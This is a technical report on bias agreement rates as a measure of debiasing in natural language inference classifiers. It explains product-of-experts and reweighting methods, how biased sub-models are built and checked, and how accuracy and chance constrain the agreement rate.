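# Bias agreement rates as a measure of debiasing: what they capture and where they mislead

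## What the bias agreement rate is and what it is used to judge

A bias agreement rate is the share of test examples on which the main model, the one being evaluated, predicts the same label as a biased sub-model. Researchers deliberately restrict the sub-model so that it can use only a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task should test. Debiasing a model means changing its training to stop it from using the shortcut. Researchers may report the rate before and after debiasing, and they usually take a fall in the rate as a sign that the model now relies less on the shortcut.

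Much of this work and most of the examples below come from natural language inference, a classification task for language models. But the measurement works for any classifier for which someone can build a sensible sub-model.

### Natural language inference and its shortcuts

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction means it is definitely false, and neutral means it might be true. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) released the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 such pairs. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is labelled entailment.

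The shortcuts in SNLI come from how people wrote it. About 2,500 crowd workers read captions of photographs they could not see. For each caption, they wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The original captions became the premises and the new ones became the hypotheses. Someone who has to write many false captions soon finds a formula, and adding "not" or "nobody" is an easy one.

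Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for traces of such formulas. They found that negation was associated with contradiction, purpose clauses with neutral, and general words such as "animal" and "outdoors" with entailment. The workers' instructions had included the sample answer "There are animals outdoors", which probably primed them. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, scored individual words by dividing the number of times a word occurs with a given label by its total occurrences. "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction over 52 occurrences. "Sleeping" scored 0.88 for contradiction over 108, since saying that people are asleep contradicts almost anything they might be doing in a photograph.

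In an invented example, the premise is "Two men are playing chess in a park" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is outside". A model that has learned only to associate "nobody" with contradiction correctly labels this pair a contradiction. It gives the same label to the premise "A park bench stands empty in the snow" and the hypothesis "Nobody is sitting on the bench", but that pair is an entailment.

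The problem also occurs outside language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word "shortcut" for decision rules that score well on ordinary benchmarks but fail on harder tests. One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails on a cow at the beach. This report instead uses "shortcut" for the feature that the rule relies on, such as the grass or the word "nobody". Language models, like hurried crowd workers, can also produce data that contains shortcuts. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained without the premises also reach high accuracy on NLI data that language models wrote.

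### Debiasing with a biased sub-model

Even the words that best predict a label in SNLI are rare, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, so a list of suspect words would miss much of the problem. Researchers instead train a model on the shortcut. In NLI this is usually a hypothesis-only model, which sees the hypothesis but not the premise. It cannot do the task properly without the premise, yet the one Gururangan and colleagues trained labelled about 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

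Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built a similar sub-model for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about an image. Their sub-model received only the question type. In the training data, "tennis" is the most common answer to questions that begin with "What sport", and a model can learn this without an image. Researchers can also restrict a sub-model's size and training. The sub-model in *DBR* (2025) has one layer, receives only the words most closely tied to the labels, and makes one pass over at most 3,000 training examples.

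An example is bias-aligned if the sub-model labels it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not. For a hypothesis-only model that has learned to rely on the word "nobody", the chess pair is bias-aligned and the bench pair is bias-conflicting. Both common debiasing methods use the sub-model's probabilities to make the main model learn less from bias-aligned examples. After training, they discard the sub-model and use only the main model at test time.

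In the method called product of experts, the main model trains as one half of a pair. Write p for the main model's probabilities over the labels and b for the sub-model's. The combined prediction is

softmax(log p + log b)

which comes to multiplying the two probabilities for each label and rescaling the products so that they add up to one. Training then applies the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, to the combined prediction, and adjusts the main model to reduce it.

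Suppose that early in training the main model gives the chess pair probabilities of 0.25 for entailment, 0.25 for neutral and 0.50 for contradiction, while the hypothesis-only model gives 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.0125, 0.0125 and 0.45, which add up to 0.475. The combined probability of contradiction, the correct label, is therefore 0.45 / 0.475 = 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. The main model alone would have had a loss of 0.69. With this loss, the strength with which an example pushes up the main model's score for the correct label equals one minus the probability of that label. This is 0.05 when the hypothesis-only model is included and 0.50 when it isn't, so the main model learns about a tenth as much from the chess pair as it otherwise would.

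The effect is reversed on the bench pair. If both models give the same probabilities as before, the correct label, which is now entailment, has a combined probability of only 0.0125 / 0.475 = 0.03. The loss rises from 1.39 to 3.64 and the push from 0.75 to 0.97.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same product by training the main model to fit whatever the biased model leaves unexplained. They show that the main model learns nothing from an example the biased model gets right with full certainty, and that it trains as usual on an example where the biased model gives every label the same probability. Clark and colleagues justify the multiplication by assuming that the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label, though they say this assumption will often be too strong.

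Example reweighting is simpler. It leaves the main model's prediction alone and multiplies the loss on each example by a weight:

weight = 1 − b(y)

where b(y) is the sub-model's probability for the correct label y. The chess pair gets a weight of 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, which shrinks its loss from 0.69 to 0.07. The bench pair gets 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and keeps nearly all of its loss, 1.32 out of 1.39. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, raise the weight to a power, by default 2, and the chess pair's weight then drops to 0.01.

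Reweighting only works if examples get different weights. In an NLI dataset, Clark and colleagues planted a cue that could usually rule out one of the three labels but not distinguish between the other two. Their sub-model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal and reweighting did poorly.

The names do not always match the method a paper used. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's loss by a power of the sub-model's confidence instead of multiplying predictions together, which makes its method a form of reweighting.

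### The rate, and the measures people confuse it with

Let N be the number of test examples, mᵢ the label that the main model predicts for example i, and sᵢ the label that the biased sub-model predicts. The bias agreement rate is

A = (1/N) Σ 1[mᵢ = sᵢ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels are the same and as 0 if they differ. Only each model's top label enters the formula. The correct label does not enter it at all.

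Here are ten invented test examples, the first five bias-aligned and the last five bias-conflicting.

| Example | Correct label | Biased sub-model | Main model | Same label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | yes |
| 2 | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction | yes |
| 3 | entailment | entailment | entailment | yes |
| 4 | neutral | neutral | neutral | yes |
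| 5 | entailment | entailment | neutral | no |
| 6 | neutral | entailment | neutral | no |
| 7 | entailment | contradiction | entailment | no |
| 8 | contradiction | neutral | contradiction | no |
| 9 | entailment | contradiction | contradiction | yes |
| 10 | neutral | contradiction | entailment | no |

The two models give the same label to examples 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, so A = 5/10 = 50%. The main model is right on seven of the ten examples and the sub-model on five.

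Several other measures that compare a main model with a biased one can give different values on the same predictions. One is agreement on correctness, the share of examples on which both models are right or both are wrong. It is 60% in the table because it also counts example 10, which both models get wrong with different labels. Two models that predict the same label are always both right or both wrong, so agreement on correctness is never lower than A, and the two are equal when a task has only two labels. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with human observers, corrects this measure for chance and calls the result error consistency.

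Another measure is the correlation between the two models' outputs. Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, correlate a model's predictions with those of a fully biased model, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues correlate the two models' losses on individual examples. Unlike A, the loss reflects the model's degree of confidence. If debiasing lowers the main model's probability for contradiction from 0.95 to 0.55 on some example, its answer and A stay the same, but its loss changes. But the loss also depends on the correct label, so a correlation of losses partly measures whether the same examples are difficult for both models. These measures are on different scales, so a fall in one can't be compared directly with a fall in another.

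Debiasing papers most often report accuracy on a hard set, which consists of the bias-conflicting examples. Gururangan and colleagues introduced this measure for SNLI, where they called the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right Easy and the others Hard. The best of the three NLI systems they tested scored 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. In the table above, the main model gets four of the five easy examples and three of the five hard ones right. Hard-set accuracy counts all errors equally, so it doesn't distinguish between example 9, where the main model repeats the sub-model's wrong label, and example 10, where it gives a different wrong label.

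Asael and colleagues object that accuracy on a hard set reflects a model's overall quality and does not show how much bias is left. Their results support this. A standard classifier built on BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, scored 80.6% on the hard part of SNLI and 90.5% on the full test set. A generative model, designed so that it could not use the hypothesis alone, scored 66.7% on the hard part and 65.9% on the full set. The standard classifier is far more accurate on the hard examples, even though it is the model whose accuracy depends on whether that shortcut works.

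### From lower agreement to less reliance

Agreement rates are attractive mostly for practical reasons. The cleanest way to test whether a model depends on a shortcut is to use data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues note that such data is costly to collect. A cheaper option is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the model handles worst. Computing it requires knowing whether the shortcut is present in each example, and natural data usually lacks that annotation. *HullProbe* (2026), which measures what classifiers of ship images rely on, has the same problem and validates its measure on planted shortcuts because the true reliance on natural data is unknown.

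An evaluator can compute an agreement rate on the ordinary test set, even without labels. The sub-model replaces annotations of which words or pixels make up the shortcut, and an evaluator who has used product of experts or reweighting already has this sub-model.

Asael and colleagues argue that if a model consistently makes the same decisions as a fully biased model, it is probably using the same biased features. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that their debiased models' losses correlated less with the biased model's losses, and took this as confirmation that debiasing had worked. Mathew interprets a fall in "bias agreement" on SNLI from 49.85% to 45.00% as reduced reliance on bias.

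Asael and colleagues infer the presence of bias from high similarity. Judging a debiasing result requires a different inference, that a drop in similarity means a drop in bias, and this follows only if four further things are true.

First, the sub-model has to capture the shortcut and little else. As He and colleagues warn, a restricted input may miss some of the bias in a dataset and may also contain information that a good model ought to use. For instance, "animal" is a more general term than "dog", so an entailment from "dog" to "animal" is sound even where the word "animal" also gives away the label. Poliak and colleagues give a clearer case from another dataset, in which hypotheses assert that some participant in an event was sentient. Without reading the premise, their hypothesis-only model accepted this claim about experts and rejected it about a campaign. That distinction is knowledge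 about the world, and a main model that lost it would agree less with the sub-model but perform worse.

Second, the agreement has to come from a shared strategy. Two models also agree when both are right, even if they reached the answer in different ways. On the chess pair, a model that compares the two sentences carefully gives the same answer as one that reacts to "nobody". In four of the five agreements in the table, both models are right, and only example 9 is a shared mistake. *Beyond accuracy* similarly points out that when classifiers are right most of the time, the cases on which they agree are poor evidence for telling their methods apart, and their few errors are the most informative.

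Third, the changed predictions must have become correct. Suppose debiasing changes the main model's answer on a single example in the table. If the answer to example 9 changes from contradiction to entailment, the model has corrected a mistake it shared with the sub-model, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. If that answer changes to neutral instead, it is still wrong and accuracy stays at 70%. If the answer to example 4 changes from neutral to entailment, the model has lost a correct answer and accuracy drops to 60%. In all three cases A falls from 50% to 40%, so an evaluator who has only these two rates cannot tell which change occurred.

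Fourth, the main model must not have replaced the old shortcut with another. Many NLI models treat a large word overlap between premise and hypothesis as a sign of entailment. A hypothesis-only model never receives the premise, so it cannot use this shortcut, and a main model could rely more on overlap even as it agreed less with the hypothesis-only model. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested for something close to this. Product of experts with a hypothesis-only model raised BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on a hard set from MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied text. On HANS, a test set built so that the overlap shortcut fails, accuracy fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. The undebiased model's HANS score varied by about 1.9 points between training runs, so the drop is not evidence that reliance on overlap grew, but the debiasing did nothing to reduce it.

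Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, found a larger effect in the opposite direction. They reweighted BERT's training examples to counter word overlap bias, and accuracy on HANS rose from 63.8% to 69.2%. But accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.6% on a test set that targets giveaway patterns in the hypothesis. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, from 83.5% to 84.2%, so a general loss of ability does not explain the fall. The hypothesis test set has only about 370 examples, so 3.3 points is about a dozen sentence pairs, and the result is better treated as a warning than as proof that the model exchanged one shortcut for another.

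## Choosing and checking the biased sub-model

A bias agreement rate compares the main model with one sub-model, so an evaluator can't interpret the rate without knowing what the sub-model learned. Researchers build sub-models mainly by removing part of the input, supplying a few hand-chosen features, limiting the sub-model's size or training, or writing a fixed rule for a cue they planted.

### Ways to build a sub-model

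Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe how to build a partial-input model. The researcher decides which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, then uses the reduced sets to train a new model from scratch and test it. This also works for word overlap. Asael and colleagues joined each premise to its hypothesis and masked every word that didn't occur in both. A model trained on the masked text correctly labelled 56.3% of MultiNLI's development set. Researchers don't need to know in advance which words predict the label, but a partial-input model learns anything predictive in the part it receives, whether or not it is a shortcut, and nothing that depends on the rest.

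With hand-chosen features, the researcher knows exactly what the sub-model can use. For word overlap, the features might be whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. A small classifier then predicts the label from these features alone, so it can't capture shortcuts the researcher didn't think of.

Even for a known shortcut, the size of the sub-model matters. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used sub-models of several sizes to debias BERT with product of experts. They tested it on MultiNLI examples where every hypothesis word is in the premise but the label is not entailment. BERT scored 28.6% without debiasing, 38.9% with a logistic regression as the sub-model, 45.3% with a very small BERT and 37.8% with a full-sized one. In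 a fact verification task, where the shortcut lies in the wording of the claim, the full-sized BERT was the best sub-model. These scores measure how useful a sub-model is for debiasing, but they suggest that no single size captures every shortcut well.

A low-capacity sub-model receives the whole input but is too small to learn the task properly. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used a two-layer BERT with 4 million parameters, against 110 million in their main model. It scored 67% on MultiNLI, compared with 84% for the main model. The researchers sorted 1,000 training examples that the small model had labelled wrongly with high confidence, and most of the errors fitted two known shortcuts that nobody had specified in advance. The model had predicted contradiction for 46% of the examples, nearly all of which had a negation in the hypothesis, and entailment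 for 51%, most of which had at least five words shared by the two sentences. On HANS, it scored 99.8% where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 0.4% where it gives the wrong one.

But such a model can also learn some of the real task. Other researchers instead limit training to a few thousand examples or a few passes over the data, but the same risk remains. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, found that the usual way of training, in which one model learns to choose among all three labels, increases this risk. That model reached high confidence in the correct label on bias-conflicting examples sooner than models that learned a separate yes-or-no question for each label. Since the shortcut points to the wrong label on those examples, the three-label model had probably begun to learn the task itself.

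A fixed rule avoids this problem because it involves no training. Asael and colleagues added one of three tokens, each representing a label, to the start of every MultiNLI hypothesis. The token matched the correct label with probability p, and otherwise they drew it at random from all three. Their biased reference always predicted the label the token represented, so its expected accuracy is p + (1 − p)/3, or 67% when p is 0.5. If the test tokens are all random, a main model that ignores them will agree with the rule on about a third of the examples, however accurate it is. Natural data has no such clear baseline. However, the rule captures only the planted cue, so it is useful for testing a debiasing method but not for identifying which natural shortcuts a model uses.

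### Comparing its accuracy with published figures

The quickest way to check a trained sub-model is to compare its accuracy with published accuracies for models with the same restriction. The table lists these for hypothesis-only models. The MultiNLI column uses only evaluation data from the same genres as the training data.

| Source | Type of model | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText, which uses words and word pairs | 67.0% | 53.9% |
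| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent, a recurrent network | 69.0% | 55.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | BERT | 70.1% | not reported |
| Asael and colleagues | BART, a pretrained encoder-decoder | 70.4% | 57.9% |
| Asael and colleagues | BERT | 70.8% | 59.8% |

On SNLI, a hypothesis-only BERT model scores less than four points higher than a hypothesis-only word-counting classifier. A new hypothesis-only model that scores 55% has probably not trained properly, and one that scores 85% has probably received information it should not have.

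The expected accuracy depends on the dataset. In the second of three rounds of the *Adversarial NLI* (2019) benchmark, a hypothesis-only version of RoBERTa, another pretrained model, scored 42.6%, and a version with the full input scored 43.3%. The scores are close because neither model can do the task. Accuracy should also be compared with the score from always choosing the most common label. On SICK, one of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, their hypothesis-only model scored 56.9% by giving every example the same label. Agreement with that model would only measure how often the main model chooses that label.

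*DBR*'s sub-model fails this check. It receives three words from each example, yet it labelled 97.25% of a sample of MultiNLI correctly, while BERT with the full input scored 84.5% on the development set. The sub-model's input may have leaked the correct label, although *DBR* treats the high accuracy as evidence that the sub-model captures shortcuts effectively. To choose the three words, *DBR* first trained a full-input BERT for 12 passes over the whole training set, then picked the words that contributed most to that BERT's score for the correct label. The 10,000 examples in the sample also came from the training set. *DBR* uses the sub-model to decide which examples to mask and does not compute agreement with it, but anyone who reused it to measure agreement would have this problem.

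*The Challenge of Debiasing NLI Models*, a preprint by Phan, reports a more puzzling result. Phan trained ELECTRA-small, a compact pretrained model, on SNLI and reports 89.69% accuracy with both sentences and 89.40% with the hypothesis alone. On the 9,842 validation examples, the full model made 1,015 errors and the "hypothesis-only" model made 1,035. (The second error count gives an accuracy of 89.48%, so one of the two figures for that model is slightly wrong.) Phan concludes that SNLI has a severe hypothesis bias and that a model can label it accurately without reasoning about the premise.

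More likely, the premise reached the "hypothesis-only" model by mistake, though I infer this from the numbers and Phan does not report it. A hypothesis-only model with the accuracies in the table would make around 2,900 errors or more on these examples, nearly three times as many as Phan's. Phan's full and "hypothesis-only" models also make similar numbers of each kind of error, as two full-input models from separate training runs would. The full model mistook contradiction for neutral 231 times and the other model did so 241 times. The counts are 224 and 215 for neutral mistaken for entailment, and 66 and 67 for entailment mistaken for contradiction. For example, the code that prepares the data might still pass both sentences to the model.

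If the sub-model did receive the premise, the agreement rate would measure how consistently two training runs of the same kind of model give the same answers. The rate would be high from the start. Even if Phan's two models never made an error on the same example, they would agree on 9,842 − 1,015 − 1,035 = 7,792 examples, or 79%. Any training change that altered the main model's answers could then lower the rate, even if it had nothing to do with the shortcut.

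The leak would also explain why Phan's debiasing failed. The method is a form of reweighting, though Phan calls it product of experts. Accuracy fell to between 88.70% and 89.09%, depending on the strength of the reweighting, and Phan concludes that hypothesis-only confidence mixes shortcuts with legitimate signals. That may well be true of hypothesis-only models. But if this model's input included the premise, the reweighting made the main model learn less from examples that are easy for an ordinary full-input model.

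An evaluator can rule out this kind of leak in a few minutes by pairing each test hypothesis with the premise from a different example. If the model really uses only the hypothesis, its predictions cannot change.

### Shortcuts the sub-model cannot see

A sub-model with the expected accuracy can still miss shortcuts that the main model uses. Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to the input of their hypothesis-only BERT. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the same kind of model with the full input. They estimate that adding the noun solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

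In one of these examples, the premise describes a boy hanging on a pole and smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted entailment, while the model that also received the word "camera" correctly predicted contradiction. In several of the most similar training examples, a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis, so the model can learn that "camera" and "crying" together mean contradiction without knowing that anyone is smiling. Since a full-input model can learn the same pattern, debiasing with a hypothesis-only model could leave that pattern in place, and agreement with the hypothesis-only model would not reveal it.

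Feng and colleagues also built datasets in which the blind spot is total. In one of them, they added a code letter to each sentence, A, C or E to the premise and B, D or F to the hypothesis, and the pair of letters determined the label:

| Premise letter | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

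Every row and every column contains all three labels, so neither letter alone predicts the label. In the most extreme version, the nine pairs of letters are the entire dataset. The main model, which receives both letters, can then score 100% by memorising the table, while a model that receives only one letter can do no better than chance. Since the main model is always right, its agreement with the hypothesis-only model equals the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, about 33%. An evaluator might take this low rate as a sign that the main model does not rely on shortcuts, even though it relies entirely on the memorised table, which is itself a shortcut.

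Evaluators can reduce this problem by computing agreement with several different sub-models, for example a hypothesis-only model, an overlap model and a model given the hypothesis plus one premise word. They cannot remove it completely because, as Feng and colleagues point out, nobody can list every shortcut a model might use.

### Legitimate evidence in the sub-model's input

The opposite problem is a sub-model that uses legitimate evidence, like the one that accepted experts as sentient but not campaigns. Such knowledge can make a hypothesis likely or unlikely regardless of the premise.

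The hypotheses in SciTail, which Poliak and colleagues also tested, were made from science questions and their answers. One example is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes". Someone who knows this fact would expect a science text to be more likely to support the sentence than a version with the wrong number, even before reading the text. In the FN+ dataset, a program made hypotheses by replacing one word in a sentence with a supposed paraphrase, which produced "That is the way the system creations". A model can guess that this does not follow from the premise because it is ungrammatical, which is clearly a shortcut. The hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label by 6.5 points on SciTail and 3.6 points on FN+, but these margins don't show how much came from knowledge and how much from shortcuts.

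Sanh and colleagues found a likely case of this problem in question answering. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage, product of experts with their small BERT reduced the main model's F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct answers, from 88.7 to 83.1. The score rose by about one point on one adversarial version of the test and fell by 0.4 on another. When they added back some of the ordinary loss, the main model recovered to 86.5 and improved on both adversarial versions by two to three points. They suggest that the small model had learned useful things about the task and that removing all of them did harm. If so, a drop in agreement with that sub-model would partly measure the loss of useful knowledge.

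The risk grows with the size of the sub-model. When Sanh and colleagues replaced their small BERT with one of 41 million parameters, the debiased main model scored only 28% on MultiNLI, below the 33% expected from random guessing.

Accuracy alone cannot show how much of a sub-model's success is legitimate, so the evaluator has to read examples. For a hypothesis-only model, a reasonable check is to sample its confident correct answers and ask whether a sensible person who had not read the premise would lean the same way for a good reason. If the answer is yes for many of the examples, the sub-model is a poor reference for measuring bias.

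### Calibration and stability

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, answers it gives a probability of 0.80 should be correct about 80% of the time. Poor calibration matters because debiasing relies on the sub-model's probabilities. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, measured the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies for several sub-models. Among those trained on MultiNLI, the gap was 9.83 for a sub-model based on word overlap features and 3.01 for a hypothesis-only model. The overlap model was overconfident and the hypothesis-only model was underconfident.

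The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides the sub-model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. In the earlier chess example, the hypothesis-only model gave probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. A constant of 2 changes them to 0.16, 0.16 and 0.68. Contradiction is still the top label, so the example counts the same way in the agreement rate. But its weight under reweighting rises from 0.10 to 0.32, so it counts about three times as much in the main model's training.

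Temperature scaling therefore cannot change the agreement rate of a trained main model, though using it during training can produce a different main model. Xiong and colleagues also tried Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction that can change the sub-model's top label and so the agreement rate. With overlap features and product of experts, accuracy on HANS was 68.1% without calibration, 69.1% with temperature scaling and 70.7% with Dirichlet calibration. These gains are modest, since scores varied by 1.5 to 3.4 points across training runs, but most of their other comparisons also favor calibration.

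Stability matters more for the rate itself. Two sub-models can have similar accuracies and still disagree on many examples, as a calculation from published figures shows. The hard part of SNLI, about 33% of the test set, consists of the examples that Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier got wrong. Asael and colleagues' hypothesis-only BERT got 32.1% of these right, or 10.6% of the whole test set. Its overall accuracy was 70.8%, so it must also have mislabeled some examples that fastText got right, about 6.8% of the test set. The two hypothesis-only models therefore gave different labels to at least 17% of the examples, although their accuracies differ by less than four points.

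Mathew reports that agreement fell by just under five points. A 17% disagreement between two reasonable sub-models could produce or hide a change of that size, so the rates before and after debiasing must come from the same sub-model, with its weights fixed.

Retraining the same architecture also changes its answers. Asael and colleagues built a hard set from the mistakes of an overlap-only model, so a model that repeated those answers would score 0% on it. Their overlap-only models averaged 9.4%, with a spread of 8.3 points across runs. It is sensible to train several copies of the sub-model from different random seeds and report the agreement rate with each. If agreement falls after debiasing by less than the copies differ, the fall could depend on which copy the evaluator used.

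### Scoring with the sub-model used in training

After debiasing, it is tempting to measure the result with the same sub-model. But debiasing trained the main model to differ from that particular sub-model. In the theory that Xiong and colleagues set out, product of experts ideally produces a main model whose probabilities m satisfy

m(y) ∝ P(y | x) / b(y)

where P(y | x) is the probability of label y given the whole input in the training data, b(y) is the sub-model's probability for it, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The formula divides by whatever the sub-model predicts, whether that prediction came from a shortcut, from legitimate evidence or from an accident of one training run.

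Suppose a task has two labels, and the whole input makes "yes" 80% likely, but an overconfident sub-model gives it 90%. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 for "yes" and 0.20 / 0.10 = 2 for "no", so after normalizing, the main model should answer "no" with a probability of about 0.69. If the sub-model had given "yes" 70%, the main model would still have answered "yes". The sub-model's overconfidence turns an agreement with the sub-model into a disagreement, and the main model gives the less likely answer.

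Sanh and colleagues evaluated their method in this circular way. They found that the main model's losses correlated less with the small BERT's losses after pure product of experts than after training that also included the ordinary loss, and took this as confirmation that the method reduces the biases the small model had learned. But they had used the same small BERT in training. The lower correlation shows that training pushed the two models apart, which is what the method is designed to do.

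Their other tests are better evidence because they don't depend on the small model. On HANS, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on the examples where the overlap shortcut fails and fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on those where it works. The average over both halves rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, which supports a real reduction in reliance on overlap. On the hard part of MultiNLI, selected with a separate hypothesis-only classifier, accuracy was 77.0% before debiasing and 76.5% after. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI fell by about three points, so the flat result on the hard part could mean that reliance on the hypothesis did not change, or that it fell while the model also became worse in general.

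The remedy is to score with a held-out sub-model, which has the same restricted input and training data as the sub-model used for debiasing but plays no part in training the main model. Training a copy from another random seed keeps the quirks of a single run from affecting the score. A different architecture is a stronger test, because two copies of BERT may make similar predictions for reasons that have little to do with the shortcut. For example, a model debiased with a hypothesis-only BERT could be scored with a hypothesis-only fastText model, which takes little compute to train.

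Reporting both rates helps show how much of a fall in agreement is specific to the training sub-model. Suppose agreement with the training sub-model falls by five points and agreement with the held-out one falls by only one. Most of the fall is then specific to the sub-model that the main model trained against, and crediting all five points to reduced reliance on the shortcut would be wrong. If both rates fall by five points, quirks of the training sub-model probably don't explain the fall. But the two sub-models have the same restriction, so they can share the same legitimate evidence and blind spots.

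## Computing agreement and correcting it for accuracy and chance

Computing the rate is easy, but both models must number the labels in the same order. Otherwise the rate is meaningless, though it can still look plausible. The rate is harder to interpret, because even two unrelated models agree often if both are accurate. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much agreement the accuracies alone would produce.

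### How accuracy limits the rate

Write a_M for the main model's accuracy and a_B for the sub-model's. Two models give the same label either when both are right or when both make the same mistake. Let R be the share of test examples that both get right and S the share on which both give the same wrong label. Then

A = R + S

The main model also gets some of the sub-model's correct examples wrong. If L is the share of test examples in this group, then a_B = R + L, and replacing R with a_B − L gives

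A = a_B + S − L

In the earlier table of ten invented examples, a_B is 50%. The models give the same wrong answer once (example 9), and the main model gets one bias-aligned example wrong (example 5), so A = 50% + 10% − 10% = 50%.

A perfect main model makes no errors, so S and L are both zero and its agreement rate is exactly a_B, the sub-model's accuracy. If the sub-model is 70% accurate, a perfect main model agrees with it 70% of the time, and a much lower rate would indicate errors in the main model.

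The equation also implies that if A is above a_B, S must be larger than L, and the models share wrong answers on at least A − a_B of the test set. If A is below a_B, the main model must be wrong on bias-aligned examples that make up at least a_B − A of the test set.

Suppose the main model is 90% accurate and the sub-model is 70% accurate. If they agree on 74% of the examples, they must share wrong answers on at least 4%, because both can be right on at most 70%. The main model is wrong on only 10%, so at least two fifths of its errors repeat the sub-model's. If they agree on 66%, the sub-model must be right and the main model wrong on at least 4% of the examples, but they can still share mistakes. For instance, the main model could repeat the sub-model's wrong label on 3% of the examples and make its other errors, another 7%, on bias-aligned examples, which the sub-model gets right. The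 agreement rate would then be 70 + 3 − 7 = 66%.

Accuracy sets a minimum and a maximum as well. The main model is wrong on 1 − a_M of the examples and the sub-model on 1 − a_B. Even if these errors never overlap, both models are right on everything else, so

A ≥ a_M + a_B − 1

The maximum comes from the examples on which exactly one model is right, since the two can't agree there. The gap between the accuracies guarantees that at least |a_M − a_B| of the examples are of this kind, so

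A ≤ 1 − |a_M − a_B|

*Beyond accuracy* derives the same limits for agreement on correctness, provided the two accuracies add up to at least 100%. If the main model's accuracy is 90% and the other's is 70%, the agreement rate must lie between 60% and 80%. The range narrows to between 65% and 75% if the main model's accuracy rises to 95%, and at 100% the rate must be exactly 70%. As the main model approaches perfect accuracy, its agreement rate must therefore move to 70%, whether it started at 78% or 62%. Whether a fall in the rate is a good sign depends partly on where it started.

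An evaluator who has the predictions and the correct labels can count R, S and L directly. The limits are mainly useful for published results, which often include only the rate and the two accuracies.

### Agreement expected by chance

Between the minimum and the maximum lies the agreement that two unrelated models would reach. For a task with k labels, this chance agreement is

C = a_M a_B + (1 − a_M)(1 − a_B) / (k − 1)

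The first term is the probability that both models are right. The second is the probability that both are wrong, divided by k − 1, the number of possible wrong labels. The formula assumes that whether one model is right on an example is independent of whether the other is. It also assumes that the models' wrong labels are independent of each other and spread evenly over the k − 1 possibilities.

With accuracies of 90% and 70% and three labels, both models are right on 63% of the examples and both are wrong on 3%. Half of the shared errors match by chance, so C = 63% + 1.5% = 64.5%. A perfect model scores 70%, as before. A model that guesses at random scores 33.3%, because it picks the sub-model's label a third of the time whether or not that label is correct.

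The random guesser has the lowest agreement rate of the three, though it doesn't reason better than the other two. Smaller losses of accuracy also lower the rate, but by less. Suppose the main model starts making extra errors unrelated to the shortcut. About 70% of them fall on bias-aligned examples, where each one removes an agreement. The other 30% fall on bias-conflicting examples, where half of them match the sub-model's wrong label and create an agreement. Each point of lost accuracy therefore changes agreement by −0.70 + 0.15 = −0.55 points. A model that drops from 90% to 85% accuracy would lose 2.75 points of agreement even if its use of the shortcut hadn't changed.

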